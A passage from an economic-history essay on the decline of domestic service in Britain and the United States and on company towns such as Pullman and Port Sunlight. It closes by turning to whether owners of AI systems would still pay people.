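| 1910 / 1911 | 1,867,000 | 93 | 24.0% | 1,361,000 | 171 |
| 1920 / 1921 | 1,484,000 | 61 | 17.9% | 1,232,000 | 141 |
| 1930 / 1931 | 2,025,000 | 68 | 19.8% | 1,484,000 | 145 |
| 1940 | 2,098,000 | 60 | 17.2% | | |
| 1950 | 1,513,000 | 34 | | | |

Stigler labeled his English series "Great Britain", but his ratios match the population of England and Wales. He also thought the 1920 American census had missed some servants, which would make the fall after 1910 smaller than it looks.

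The number of servants in the United States peaked in 1940, but the number per family had been falling since 1900. In Germany it halved between 1895 and 1933. In England the fall was slow until 1931 and then steep, from 37 servants per 1,000 people to 17 in 1951. In 1931, service still occupied about one in four of the 5.6 million working women recorded in the *1931 Census of England and Wales, Occupation Tables*.

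Most employers kept few servants. In 1931 only 4.8 per cent of families in England and Wales had a live-in servant, according to A Vision of Britain's *1931 Census of England and Wales, General Report*, and more than three-quarters of those had just one. A maid who worked alone had no colleagues in the house to organise with.

### Board, lodging and a "character"

A live-in servant received part of her pay as a bed and meals, so if she was dismissed she lost her home as well as her income. General servants in 33 American states earned an average of $3.16 a week in cash around 1899, according to Stigler's *The Wages and Hours of Servants* (1946). Because a servant lived in, the family could call on her at almost any time. American employers reported that their servants were on call for twelve hours a day and busy for nine. The servants reported being on call for thirteen hours and busy for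 more than twelve. Factory workers then averaged about 60 hours a week.

To find another job, a servant needed a "character", a reference from her last employer. HRM Guide's *The Victorian Character Reference* reprints a household dictionary of 1858–59, which describes asking for one as customary and warns readers about false ones. English law did not require an employer to write one. If he knowingly praised a thief who then robbed her next employer, he could be liable for the loss, but a servant he honestly but wrongly called a thief had no claim against him unless she could show malice. Refusing to write a character was therefore the safest legal course for him, but it could leave her without work.

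A mistress did not have to give the same servant a reference twice, according to a manual on Edwardian Promenade's *The Engagement of Servants* page. A servant who left a good place for a bad one therefore could not count on her earlier employer and depended on what the bad one chose to write.

Nash's halfway formula gives a rough idea of the effect on pay. Suppose a mistress values a maid's work at 100. Another household would pay the maid 40 if she had a character, and without one she could earn 10 from casual washing. If $p$ is the chance that her mistress would write a good character, her outside option is

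$$b = 40p + 10(1 - p)$$

A maid who is certain of a good reference (then called a "character") earns 70, and one who is certain of none earns 55. If she has an even chance of getting one, her outside option is 25 and her wage is 62.5. Nash took each side's outside option as given, but here the mistress controls part of the maid's. Even if the effect on wages was small, as Binmore's experiment suggests it might be, any mistress, including an honest and kind one, could still make it very hard for her maid to leave.

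A family about to let a stranger into the house had good reason to ask whether she was honest, and a good reference helped a girl with little schooling move to a better job. But servants objected to the employer's right to withhold one. In March 1896 the Domestic Servants' Union petitioned the House of Commons to change the law, with 10,000 signatures, equal to less than 1 per cent of the country's servants. A year later the Home Secretary, Sir Matthew White Ridley, agreed that there was "doubtless much hardship" but did not think legislation could remedy it, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

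### The servant problem

Around the same time, employers in Britain and the United States were complaining of a "servant problem": good servants were hard to find and harder to keep. In 1908 Maine's Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that perhaps 10,000 permanent places for servants stood empty in the state, about one for every servant working there. The bureau found this unreasonable, because a servant there typically earned $4 a week plus room and board, which was more than girls earned in shops and factories. It blamed "a distinct line of social caste" between servants and other working women. Stigler suspected that the wages on offer for the empty places were low.

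English servants' wages rose about 140 per cent between 1824 and 1900, twice as fast as the wages of women in factories, according to a 1908 estimate cited by Stigler. The social reformers Sidney and Beatrice Webb were struck that servants had done so well without unions. They thought it was because a mistress depended on her servant for her daily comfort, and the servant had a "hundred and one ways of making herself disagreeable". But a mistress with many applicants could replace a disagreeable maid, so the Webbs' explanation works only when servants are scarce.

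Many historians have explained the scarcity of servants by arguing that young working-class women found service oppressive and left it as factories, shops and offices offered more jobs, a view Todd summarises in *Domestic Service and Class Relations in Britain, 1900-1950*. Other historians have used servants' memoirs to argue that many enjoyed the work. Garrett, in *The Dawning of a New Era*, examined census returns from thirteen districts between 1891 and 1921 and doubted that job openings for women were growing as fast as people at the time believed. England and Wales had more servants in 1911 than in 1901, which supports Garrett's caution.

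The First World War drew some women away from domestic service, but not for long. The number of servants fell by about a tenth between 1911 and 1921, then rose by a quarter of a million over the next ten years. By 1931 more than 480,000 women in England and Wales were out of work, and service was probably the job still open to many of them. Stigler thought that a major war speeds up the decline of service only if the economy can offer women other jobs afterwards.

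Governments between the wars did little to make the work more attractive. In June 1922 a member of Parliament asked how many women had been in domestic service before the war or, failing that, how many now drew unemployment pay. He may have suspected that benefits were keeping women out of service. The Minister of Labour replied that about 1.2 million women had been in indoor service in 1911 and that fewer than 57,500 unemployed women were drawing benefit (Hansard, 1922). Even if all of them had become maids, the number of servants would have risen by only about 5 per cent. The minister also confirmed that service was not an insured trade, so a maid's work earned her no right to unemployment benefit.

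In 1926 Canada's immigration department issued a pamphlet, *Housework in Canada*, to recruit women from abroad. In the United States, officials relied on persuading employers, and in 1946 the Women's Bureau was still encouraging them to keep to set wages and hours voluntarily.

### Why the numbers fell

Stigler concluded that American families had become less eager to hire servants. If women had left service only for better jobs, employers would have had to raise servants' pay faster than other women's. But between 1899 and 1939, American servants' cash wages rose by about 130 per cent, while factory earnings rose by about 175 per cent. Stigler had limited trust in both figures, but he was confident that servants' wages had risen no faster.

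The supply of servants shrank as well. About a tenth of immigrants to the United States had been servants before they came, and immigration fell from nearly a million a year in 1906–10 to 44,000 a year in 1931–35. Since servants became scarcer but their wages did not rise relative to other workers' wages, both supply and demand must have fallen.

Household appliances are the most familiar explanation for the fall in demand for servants. Stigler (1946), in *Factors Affecting the Income of Servants*, records that American sales of washing machines rose from about 3,000 in 1909 to 500,000 in 1919 and more than 1.4 million in 1939, while the wholesale price of a standard model fell from about $80 in 1926 to $30 in 1939. Work also moved out of the house. Bakeries used 15 per cent of the country's wheat flour in 1899 and 43 per cent in 1939, and canned vegetable production per person rose fivefold.

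The dates fit this explanation badly. The steepest fall in domestic service before the Second World War came between 1910 and 1920, when few homes had a washing machine or a vacuum cleaner. Stigler points out that washing machines may even have created some work for servants, because families began washing at home what they had been sending out. In 1899 the economist Thorstein Veblen argued that machines had already made servants unnecessary and that people kept them mainly for show. Stigler disagreed, suggesting that Veblen had overlooked the work children create.

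Stigler's preferred explanation in 1956 for the fall in the number of servants was that incomes had become more equal, with the richest families' incomes dropping relative to everyone else's. In 1935–36 the 2.6 per cent of American families with incomes above $5,000 accounted for 46 per cent of all spending on servants. A family with a 1 per cent higher income spent about 2 per cent more on servants, so the rise in average incomes since 1900 should otherwise have increased the number of servants.

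Stigler tested this by comparing American states in 1940. For each extra percentage point of a state's income that went to its richest 1 per cent, the state had about 0.5 more servants per 100 families, against a national average of about six. Average income made no difference once he allowed for servants' wages and the share of the top 1 per cent. Delaware, a small state, may have influenced the result, because its top 1 per cent received 32 per cent of all income, about twice the share in the next highest state. Stigler also dated the clearest fall in top incomes to the years after 1929, which is too late to explain the decade before 1920.

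The two world wars give a better test of whether other jobs mattered. Between 1939 and 1944 the United Kingdom lost two-thirds of its servants, while the United States and Canada lost a fifth of theirs. Appliances cannot have spread that fast. British women went back into service after 1918, but most did not after 1945. In 1951 England and Wales had roughly 700,000 fewer servants than in 1931, but the number of working women had grown by almost 700,000, to 6.27 million in the *1951 Census of England and Wales, Occupation Tables*. The number of women working outside service had therefore grown by about a third.

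Domestic service probably declined because other jobs improved and inequality fell. A family can afford a full-time servant only if its income is several times the servant's. Better jobs raised the pay servants could get elsewhere, while the falling income share of the rich left fewer families able to match it. Stigler estimated that a 1 per cent rise in servants' wages cut the number employed by about 2.3 per cent. Appliances had less effect on the timing, but they made it easier for middle-class families to manage when the maid left.

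### Black women in the American South

About 42 per cent of Black working women in the United States were servants in 1900, and 54 per cent were by 1940. Among US-born white working women, the share fell from 22 per cent in 1900 to 10 per cent in 1930. Stigler gave two reasons for the difference: service required no schooling, and employers in many other industries refused to hire Black women.

Immigrant families could leave service within a generation. In 1900 foreign-born white women were about twice as likely as women with American-born parents to be servants, but immigrants' US-born daughters were only slightly more likely. Black families faced the same discrimination in each generation.

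In 1939 a full-time female servant earned an average of $527 a year in the Northeast and $248 in the South, where about four servants in five were not white. When Stigler compared cities of similar size and with similar shares of non-white servants, he found no systematic regional difference in pay. Employers in the South could pay very little because the women had so few other job offers.

Even white families with modest incomes could therefore afford help. In 1935–36, 57 per cent of white families with incomes of $1,000 to $1,249 in south-eastern villages paid for household help, compared with 3 per cent of such families in New York City. *An American Dilemma*, the economist Gunnar Myrdal's study of race relations, gives these figures and reports typical weekly wages for live-in and other servants of $1.75 to $6 in Georgia and $4 to $21 in New York. By one estimate in the book, servants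 across the country worked about 72 hours a week, and hours were especially long in the South.

Generosity made some difference to pay. In eight cities or groups of cities in 1935–36, families with incomes of $7,500 to $10,000 mostly paid their servants between 70 and 200 per cent more than families with incomes of $2,500 to $3,000. Stigler thought some of the gap came from personal kindness and inexperienced bargaining, and some from richer families hiring better servants. But kindness probably does not explain why servants in Georgia earned so much less than servants in New York, since it is unlikely to have varied that much between the two states.

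The Second World War gave many Black women a way out of domestic service. Time reported, apparently during the war, that San Francisco had gone in eighteen months from two domestic workers for every job to ten jobs for every worker. Between 1940 and 1950 the share of employed Black women who worked in service fell from 60 to 42 per cent. American servants' full-time earnings rose by 165 per cent, from $533 to $1,414, while those of all workers rose by 132 per cent. Stigler did not think the gap was wide enough to show strong competition for Black women's labour. But it reversed the pattern of the previous forty years, when servants' pay had at best kept up with other women's.

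### Paid service returns

Todd argues that domestic service in Britain changed but never disappeared. The live-in housemaid of the 1900s gave way to the part-time cleaner of the 1950s, and by the time Todd was writing, one British household in ten employed some domestic help. A cleaner who works for five families and loses one keeps her home and four-fifths of her income. Like Smith's jeweller, she is safer because no one customer provides most of her living.

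In *The New Economy of Fealty* (Project Syndicate, 2014), the historian Harold James describes nannies, tutors, personal trainers and design consultants as a return to the personal dependence of preindustrial times. He treats the court of Louis XIV as the high point of the old service economy. That comparison seems overdrawn, because most of these workers have many clients and don't depend on one patron as courtiers at Versailles did.

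Mazzolari and Ragusa (2013), in *Spillovers from High-Skill Consumption to Low-Skill Labor Markets*, measured how much of this work depends on high earners. They studied services that people could otherwise do for themselves, such as cooking, cleaning and childcare. In 2004, American households headed by someone with a postgraduate degree spent 11 per cent of their budget on these services, compared with 4.5 per cent where the head had not finished high school. In 2005 these services employed a quarter of the lowest-paid tenth of workers and fewer than 2 per cent of the best-paid tenth.

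Mazzolari and Ragusa then compared 242 American cities between 1980 and 2005 to see whether these jobs grew faster where the best-paid tenth of workers took a growing share of all wages. That share can also grow because cleaners' wages fall, which would make cleaners cheaper to hire. To avoid this problem, they predicted each city's top pay from national trends in the occupations its best-paid workers held in 1980.

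Hours worked in these services grew by about 8 per cent more where the top tenth's share grew by 4 percentage points more. In a version with more controls, the difference was 16 per cent. Mazzolari and Ragusa calculate that high earners' spending explains about a third of the growth in these jobs among workers without degrees in the 1990s, and a tenth in the 1980s, though the estimate behind those shares is only weakly significant. Their wage results are consistent with this. Among the lowest-paid workers without degrees, a 4-point rise in the top share went with a 0.4 per cent pay rise in these services and a 1.2 per cent fall in other jobs.

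In the study's model, well-paid people buy these services because their own time is expensive. A lawyer who hires a nanny in order to work is closer to McCulloch's merchant, who needed servants to earn his income, than to a duke with footmen. The study therefore shows what happens when highly paid workers grow richer, but it is weaker evidence about owners who live on capital and don't need to free up time for work.

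Some new jobs do look more like responses to taste. In *New Frontiers*, the economists David Autor and Anna Salomons (2019) sorted job titles that had appeared in the United States since 1970 and called one group "wealth work", meaning in-person services for affluent customers. Their examples include nail technicians, dog groomers, sommeliers and singing messengers. In 2015 wealth work accounted for 6.8 per cent of all American jobs and 52 per cent of the jobs in new occupations. Its workers earned almost exactly the average wage, but 41 per cent of them had degrees, compared with 35 per cent of all workers, so they were probably earning less than similarly educated people in other jobs. Women held 62 per cent of these jobs, compared with 44 per cent of all jobs.

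Autor and Salomons sorted the titles by hand and described the results as preliminary. Some of the categories are doubtful, since people who are far from affluent also see marriage counsellors and exercise physiologists. A later paper from the project, *New Frontiers* (2024), suggests that new kinds of work pay well at first because few people have the skills they need. It also finds that automation has eroded demand for labour more strongly over the past four decades, while the boost to demand from innovations that create new work has not kept pace.

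Domestic work is still one of the world's largest occupations. The UN's International Labour Organization counted 75.6 million domestic workers using data from 155 countries, according to WIEGO's *Domestic workers worldwide*. An earlier count found at least 52.6 million in 2010, up 19 million since the mid-1990s, according to The Nation's *The Global Domestic Workforce Is Enormous*. Part of the increase between the two counts comes from a broader definition, which now includes more kinds of domestic worker, such as those who work through agencies. Only 6 per cent of domestic workers have full social protection against risks such as sickness, unemployment and old age, according to ThePrint's *Only 6 per cent domestic workers have comprehensive social security*.

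### Visas that tie a worker to one employer

Some migrant domestic workers cannot take advantage of the demand for their labour because the law keeps them with one employer. Britain issues about 20,000 Overseas Domestic Worker visas a year to people who come with an employer from abroad (London Assembly, *Assembly calls for changes to the domestic worker visa*, 2025). Before 1998, families brought domestic workers in as visitors or as employees of one named person, and a worker who left risked detention and removal (Roberts, *Overseas Domestic Worker visa review*, 2026). After a long campaign by the workers and a trade union, the government created a visa in 1998 that recognised them as workers and let them change employer and renew their visas (Roberts, 2026).

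In April 2012 the government withdrew those rights, limiting new arrivals to six months without renewal and tying them to the employer they came with, according to the Overseas Domestic Workers Coalition (2025). Since 2016 they have again been able to change employer, but only within the six months. The government argues, in the same briefing, that this lets them escape abuse. Roberts answers that few decent families want a nanny who must leave the country within months. These workers therefore have a legal right to leave an employer but very poor alternatives if they do.

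Kalayaan, a charity that supports these workers, compared the conditions they reported before and after the 1998 change. In 1996 all of them reported working an average of 17 hours a day, and in 2010 48 per cent did. These workers had gone to a charity for help, so they were probably worse off than most. The comparison still helps test whether servants gain mainly when other employers need their labour. London families wanted nannies and housekeepers in both years, and there is no sign that employers had become kinder. The main change was that a worker could accept another family's offer without losing her right to stay.

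In August 2026 the Home Office was reviewing the visa. The next month the government announced a change for another group, migrants on Skilled Worker visas. *UK changes visa rules to let modern slavery victims leave abusive employers* (New Zimbabwe, 2026) reports that these migrants may now leave an abusive employer and work elsewhere without risking their immigration status, but only once the authorities have formally recognised them as victims of modern slavery.

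## Company towns, 1880 to the present

A dismissed housemaid lost her lodging along with her wages, and in a company town one firm could do the same to thousands of people. The firm often paid the police and owned the shop where residents bought their food. Boyd's *The Company Town* describes American firms that also collected the rubbish and settled residents' disputes. Because the firm owned the land, it could stop anyone else from opening a rival shop or building houses to let.

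Many firms built towns because nobody else would. Mines had to be where the coal was, and in thinly settled country there were few houses nearby. Boyd reports that in the early 1920s, 65 to 80 per cent of miners in southern Appalachia and the Rocky Mountains lived in company towns, compared with 10 to 20 per cent in most of the Midwest.

Unlike most patrons, the owners of company towns needed their workers, because they sold what the workers made. But they also owned the houses and streets, so they could impose their tastes on how the workers lived, including whether a worker could buy a beer near home.

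### Scrip and eviction

Many coal companies let miners draw part of their wages before payday in scrip, usually tokens or coupons for use at the company store. On payday the company deducted what the miner had drawn and paid him the rest in cash. In *Did Coal Miners "Owe Their Souls to the Company Store"?* (1986), the economic historian Price Fishback found that miners were generally not in debt to the store. Even so, scrip was worth less to them than cash. In West Virginia in 1908, some saloons and independent shopkeepers bought it for 65 to 85 per cent of its face value and spent it at the company store, though most companies forbade the trade. A miner who sold scrip for cash before payday could lose up to 35 per cent of its face value.

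In the early years some companies required miners to shop at the company store, though Boyd thinks this had mostly stopped by the 1920s. Some also kept out pedlars and deliveries from independent shops. Many union contracts had a clause that let miners buy wherever they pleased. The economist William Boal, in Marketplace's *In a company town, how much power does the company have* (2024), takes this as a sign of how much miners resented the pressure to use the company store.

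Eviction was a more serious threat than scrip. A miner could rent his house only while he worked for the company, or at least stayed on good terms with it, and the company could usually end his lease at five days' notice. Companies commonly used these leases to evict strikers. Losing his house made it harder for a miner to refuse the company's terms, and it freed the house for the men the company wanted to hire in his place.

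In a survey quoted in *Unfettered*, a post on the blog Bet On It, Fishback agrees that companies owned houses partly for this reason. But he doubts it was the main reason, because strikes were common everywhere and company housing was not. He also thinks miners had good reasons to rent. A man who bought a house beside an isolated mine would have found it harder to leave, and might have lost his savings if the mine closed.

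### George Pullman's town

George Pullman's company built and repaired railway cars and ran sleeping cars on about three-quarters of American railway mileage. In 1880 it bought land about ten miles from Chicago, where it built a factory and a town called Pullman. By September 1884 the town had 8,203 residents. George Pullman later told a government inquiry that he wanted homes attractive enough to draw the best mechanics (Pullman and Wickes, *The Strike at Pullman*). He refused to sell lots in the town because private owners might have let in "baneful" influences. Workers could buy houses outside the town.

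The economist Richard Ely spent ten days in the company town of Pullman and described it in an 1885 article, *Pullman*. The houses were brick, the streets clean and the lawns trim, and even the cheapest flats had running water and gas. About seven residents in a thousand died each year, half the rate in the surrounding district, though a town of recently arrived workers probably had few old people. The company sold cheap wallpaper and hung it for free. Ely thought wages matched those nearby and rents were about three-fifths of Chicago's. He believed the town as a whole earned its owners a good profit, and he admired George Pullman for showing that beauty could make money.

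The only bar in Pullman was in the hotel, though there were thirty just outside the town. The library had 6,000 books and charged $3 a year, more than two days' pay for a labourer earning $1.30 a day. The company owned the only church and left it empty because no congregation could pay the rent. When the company wanted a census, an officer ordered one. Its leases allowed it to evict tenants on ten days' notice without giving a reason.

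Ely could not find one resident of Pullman who would criticise the town in print under his own name. A Baptist minister once spoke up for a family that the company had evicted, and his congregation soon drifted away. The company also discouraged a proposal by some of the men for mutual accident insurance. Ely took his wife's boots to one shoemaker after another to have the buttons sewn back on, so that he could hear honest opinions. One woman told him that residents called living there "camping out". He concluded that Pullman was "benevolent, well-wishing feudalism" and warned that even well-meaning owners would abuse such power under pressure.

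### The wage cuts of 1893 and 1894

The depression of 1893 put the Pullman company under pressure. In the year to July 1893 its Pullman shops had employed about 4,500 people on average. In August nobody invited the company to bid for new work, and by 1 November the shops employed fewer than 1,100. George Pullman then cut wages and took contracts at or below cost. By April 1894 employment was back to nearly 3,300.

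The company cut wages by an average of about 25 per cent but did not lower the rents. The average shop worker had earned $614 in the year to July 1893, about $51 a month. If he rented a five-room cottage at the $17 a month that Ely had recorded, he had $34 left. The wage cut would have reduced that to about $21, a loss of more than a third. Many men were also working short hours. One of them, Coombs, earned only $345.68 in the year to April 1894.

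President Grover Cleveland appointed the United States Strike Commission to investigate the strike that followed. In *The Pullman Strike*, the commission found that the company had not cut the salaries of its officers, managers or superintendents. Leaving aside the town's sanitation and appearance, it judged that rents were 20 to 25 per cent higher than in Chicago or nearby towns. The flower beds, it wrote, had "little money value to employees, especially when they lack bread". Ely had found the opposite about rents nine years earlier. He may have counted the sewers and lawns as part of what tenants paid for, and rents elsewhere may have fallen in the depression.

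The company replied that rents and wages were separate matters. It said the houses had earned it only 3.82 per cent in the past year, below the 6 per cent it had planned. It pointed out that only a third of the shop workers were its tenants. The commission accepted that workers could live elsewhere, but found that they were afraid to, because they expected the company to favour its tenants when work was short.

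The company's accounts, which the commission gives in *Pullman's Palace Car Company*, show who bore most of the loss.

| | Year to July 1893 | Year to July 1894 |
|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | $7,223,719 | $4,471,701 |
| Dividends paid | $2,520,000 | $2,880,000 |

The wage figure for 1894 is low partly because the strike closed the shops for almost three months of that year. But the company also had nearly $25 million in undivided profits. By its own count, which left out interest and wear on the machinery, it lost $52,069 on the contracts it won between August 1893 and May 1894, less than 2 per cent of the dividends. George Pullman said he took these contracts to keep his men in work. The commission thought he mainly wanted to stop the plant rusting, keep competitors out and go on collecting rent.

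The workers may have been better off with poorly paid jobs than with none, and the company may have needed them again as soon as trade recovered. Until then, it needed so few of them that it could set the terms.

### The strike and the ruling

In March 1894 the workers organised for the first time in the town's history and joined the American Railway Union, a new union that admitted only white railway workers. That May a committee of about forty asked the company to restore the workers' old wages, but it refused. On the evening of 10 May the local branches voted to strike, against the advice of the union's national officers. The company then laid off the 600 people who had not joined the strike and kept the shops closed until August.

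The Civic Federation of Chicago, a group of prominent citizens, twice urged arbitration. The company answered that there was nothing to arbitrate. In June it refused even to receive messages from the union, whose members then stopped handling trains that included Pullman cars. The boycott disrupted railways across the country. President Cleveland sent in the army, and a federal court ordered the union to stop. The union's leader, Eugene Debs, ignored the order and went to jail.

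The strikers lost, and anyone who wanted a job at Pullman afterwards had to leave the union. The commission estimated in *Losses and Crimes During the Pullman Dispute* that about 3,100 Pullman workers lost at least $350,000 in wages, or $113 each. The railways lost about $4.7 million in earnings. Protest, which Hirschman called voice, could cost an owner a great deal, but most of the cost here fell on companies that did not set Pullman's wages.

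The commission blamed both sides. In *The American Railway Union*, it said the union had made a mistake by admitting workers who built cars but did not run trains. It also said the company, which would not deal with any union, was "behind the age". The town weakened the workers in less obvious ways too. They could not own land there, so they had few ties to the town and little reason to care for it. The company paid a doctor to treat injured men free, but he also took their written statements about the cause, pressed them to accept whatever settlement the company offered, and usually testified for the company if they sued. In its *Report on the Chicago Strike*, the commission urged employers to recognise unions and to explain wage cuts before making them.

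In October 1898, the year after George Pullman died, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that his company had no right to own the town. Its charter allowed it to make railway cars and hold the land needed for that. The company argued that it had needed the houses too, because in 1880 there were hardly any within two miles and good mechanics would not have come without them, and that the houses were a poor investment. The court answered that private builders and shopkeepers would have come if the company had left them room, since a large city was only a few miles away. It distinguished Pullman from remote mines and sawmills, where earlier judges had allowed company housing.

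The judges conceded that the company's motives may have been partly charitable, but held that a town whose streets, shops and churches all belonged to one corporation was "incompatible with the theory and spirit of our institutions". They particularly objected that one owner could decide who sold food there. The company sold the houses over about the next ten years. The ruling freed the tenants from the company as their landlord, but did nothing about the wages that had started the strike.

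### Port Sunlight

George Pullman expected his tenants to pay for the lawns, but William Lever, an English soap manufacturer, paid for them himself at Port Sunlight, the village he began for his workers near Liverpool in 1888. It eventually had some 800 houses. Lever set rents to cover upkeep and took no return on the money he had spent on building. He called this "prosperity-sharing" and thought it better than giving workers part of the profits in cash. He told them cash would do them little good if they spent it on "bottles of whisky, bags of sweets, or fat geese at Christmas". If they left the money with him, he said, he would use it to give them good houses and healthy recreation.

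In 1909 Lever began sharing profits directly by giving workers certificates that paid dividends but that they could not sell. The firm could cancel a worker's certificates for misconduct, including disloyalty.

Some workers disliked this intensely. In 1919 the secretary of an engineers' union branch wrote to Lever that "no man of an independent turn of mind" could breathe the air of Port Sunlight for long. He thought profit-sharing made workers servile. He was speaking for trade unionists, and many tenants were probably glad to have houses far better than most in Liverpool. Lever still resembled Pettit's kind master. His tenants lived well, but a man who lost his job could also lose his house and his share of the profits.

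### Did company stores cheat miners?

Most company towns were plainer than Pullman and Port Sunlight, and economists have tried to measure how much the owners exploited their residents. Fishback studied early twentieth-century American coal towns. He reasoned that miners choosing between mines would consider everything each one offered, including the wage, the rent and the prices at the store. If miners could move easily, a company that charged more at its store would have to pay higher wages to keep them.

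Much of Fishback's evidence comes from the United States Coal Commission, which surveyed mining districts in 1922. In two southern West Virginia districts, food cost 9 and 5 per cent more than in Charleston, the nearest city. In one of them, the cost of carrying flour from the city explained half of the difference in flour prices. Company stores charged 4.2 per cent more than independent ones in southern West Virginia, and 7 per cent more in Alabama. Rents were about normal for the time. Companies that put in flush toilets or similar sanitation paid wages about 3.4 per cent lower, as one would expect if miners were weighing pay and living conditions together.

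Store prices also depended on how badly a company needed men. During one upturn, a non-union operator attracted workers by cutting his store's prices "to the bone". At the Stonega mines in Virginia, store profits were between 10 and 15 per cent of sales from 1910 to 1915, and then averaged about 6 per cent until 1929.

Miners moved often. In 1921 the number who left in a year was about 115 per cent of the number on the payroll, a rate close to that of factories. Fishback concluded that the ability to leave limited employers' power, though he also credited strikes and unions in some places. Cafe Hayek's *Labor Market Research* (2013) quotes his conclusion about leaving to argue against minimum-wage laws.

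Boyd's results from the same survey are less favourable to company towns. He built a food price index to compare districts, which the Coal Commission had declined to do. Prices were as much as 15 per cent lower in districts with few company towns, and real incomes in a district such as Illinois were about 70 per cent higher than in districts where company towns were common. He suggests that miners moved easily between mines in a district but not between districts. If so, competition among neighbouring mines could have stopped each store from overcharging while pay across the district stayed low. But Illinois miners had a strong union and most of those in southern West Virginia had none, so company towns can't explain the whole 70 per cent difference.

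### Boal's test in West Virginia

Boal's *Testing for Employer Monopsony in Turn-of-the-Century Coal Mining* (1995) tested whether mine owners could hold wages down, as a monopsony would. It used yearly figures from 1897 to 1932 for non-union counties in West Virginia, where 79 per cent of miners lived in company housing in the early 1920s.

The test depends on how many workers a firm loses when it cuts wages. Economists call the percentage it loses after a 1 per cent cut the elasticity of labour supply, $\varepsilon$. A firm with no competitors for its workers has a low elasticity. It will choose a wage at which the gap between what the last worker brings in and what he is paid, as a share of his pay, is

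$$E = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

If a 1 per cent wage cut drives away 5 per cent of the workers, the gap between what workers produce and what they are paid is one-fifth of their wage, and if it drives away everyone, the gap is zero. Boal estimated that a West Virginia mine that cut wages by 1 per cent would lose at least 2 per cent of its men in the same year and most of them eventually. A company that considered only that year could therefore have opened a gap of up to 50 per cent.

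A company that planned to stay in business would have thought further ahead, since low wages this year would leave it short of men next year. Let $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_L$ be the elasticities in the short and long run, and $r$ the rate at which the company discounts next year's money. The gap is then a weighted average of the two:

$$E = \frac{r}{1+r}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon_S} + \frac{1}{1+r}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon_L}$$

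With $r$ at 10 per cent, the short run gets a weight of only about 9 per cent. If $\varepsilon_S$ is 2, the first term is about 4.5 per cent, and the second is close to zero because almost everyone leaves in the end. The total is close to the gap of about 5 per cent that Boal and Ransom give for the coalfields in *Monopsony in American Labor Markets*. They contrast the coalfields with baseball before 1976, when each player could work for only one team and received less than half of what he was worth to that team.

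A mine owner who expected to go bankrupt the next year had less reason to care about his reputation, so the figure may be too low for some mines in bad years. Employers could also pay close to competitive wages and still have a good deal of control over people's lives. Ely thought wages in Pullman were no lower than those nearby, but its residents were still afraid to talk to him.

Newer work on Illinois is less favourable to employers. Rubens (2024), in *Labor Market Power and Factor-Biased Technology Adoption*, modelled bargaining between mine owners and the miners' union between 1884 and 1902. He estimates that owners took a third of the gains from mining in 1890 and almost half by 1902. In his model, owners with more power also bought more coal-cutting machines, because they kept more of what the machines earned. With one standard deviation more power, they would have used 21 per cent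 more machines but produced 21 per cent less coal, because they would have hired fewer men to keep wages down. Boal studied a different state with a method that doesn't allow for bargaining, so both estimates could be right.

### Schools for banana workers

The United Fruit Company held a large land concession in Costa Rica from 1899 to 1984 and built towns there for its banana workers. In *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development*, Méndez and Van Patten (2022) studied the company's lasting effects by comparing households just inside the concession's boundary with households just outside it, using census data from 1973 to 2011. Because the company might have chosen better land, they used a stretch of the boundary whose position was unrelated to land quality. Any sharp difference at that line is therefore probably due to the company.

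Households inside the boundary lived better than those outside, and the difference lasted after the company left. An earlier version of the paper, *Multinationals, Monopsony and Local Development*, found that they were 29 per cent less likely to be poor.

The company's documents show constant concern about attracting and keeping enough workers. Méndez and Van Patten found that it therefore spent heavily on schools and health care, and spent more where workers could move more easily. In a brief for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, they add that a large foreign firm can make an area worse off where workers cannot leave.

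The study compares workers with their poor rural neighbours, so it doesn't show that the workers were paid what they were worth. But it separates an owner's wish to look after workers from his wish to keep them, which are easy to confuse at Port Sunlight because Lever had both. In Costa Rica, benefits were greater when workers had better chances of leaving.

### When coal needed fewer miners

American coal miners had one of the country's strongest unions by 1950, but they still lost most of their jobs over the next decade. In March 1950, John L. Lewis, president of the United Mine Workers, signed a national agreement with the coal companies. He had long believed that an industry with fewer, well-paid miners was better than one with many poor ones. He accepted machines in return for higher wages and a payment of 30 cents per ton to the union's welfare and retirement fund.

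The US Bureau of Mines counted the results for bituminous coal, which was most of the industry.

| | 1950 | 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Miners | 416,000 | 169,000 |
| Coal mined (million tons) | 516 | 416 |
| Tons per miner per day | 6.8 | 12.8 |

Coal mining lost 247,000 jobs, six in every ten, in the ten years after 1950. Demand was falling as railways changed to diesel and families heated their homes with oil and gas, but output fell by only a fifth. If output per miner had stayed at its 1950 level, that drop would have eliminated about 80,000 jobs. The other two-thirds of the losses came from mine owners needing fewer men for each ton.

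By then companies had begun to leave the towns as well. Miners could drive to work, so the firms had less reason to be landlords, and many sold the houses to the people living in them. Boyd notes that some towns became ordinary communities, while many others emptied when the mine shut. Miners who had bought their houses then had trouble selling them, because few people wanted a house beside a closed mine. Fishback thought renting had protected miners from this risk. McDowell County, in the southern West Virginia coalfield, had almost 99,000 people in 1950, about 51,000 in 1970 and 19,000 in 2020.

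The welfare fund collected money on each ton of coal, so coal cut by machines paid for the pensions of miners the machines had replaced. Smith's dismissed retainers had nothing like this. From 1948 a miner who retired at 62 after twenty years' work could draw $100 a month, and in 1956 the fund opened ten hospitals in Kentucky, Virginia and West Virginia. Lewis had won the fund while the companies still needed hundreds of thousands of miners.

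The fund did much less for men who were too young to retire, and a miner who lost his job at 45 in 1955 had usually lost his claim to the industry's support too. In 1960 the fund stopped giving free medical care to miners who had been out of work for more than a year. As its income fell with coal production, it cut the pension to $75 in 1961 and gave up its hospitals over the next few years. A church-backed charity took them over with federal help.

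Public money then filled part of the gap. In May 1961 a family from McDowell County became the first to use food stamps in a federal trial that later became a national programme. Congress set up a regional commission in 1965 to build roads and clinics in Appalachia, and from 1969 it paid benefits to miners disabled by black lung, a disease caused by coal dust. By 2019 the union's main pension plan was close to running out of money because so few companies were paying into it, and Congress voted to support it with federal funds. Though retired miners could no longer threaten to stop coal production, they could still vote and lobby Congress.

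## Would AI owners still pay for people? The argument of 2025 and 2026

Mechanised coal mines still needed some miners, but if machines could do all productive work better and more cheaply than people, the owners of AI systems and robots would need no workers. They could still choose to pay people, as princes paid painters. In 2025 and 2026 economists argued about how much the owners would spend this way, and on whom.

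### Three limits to automation

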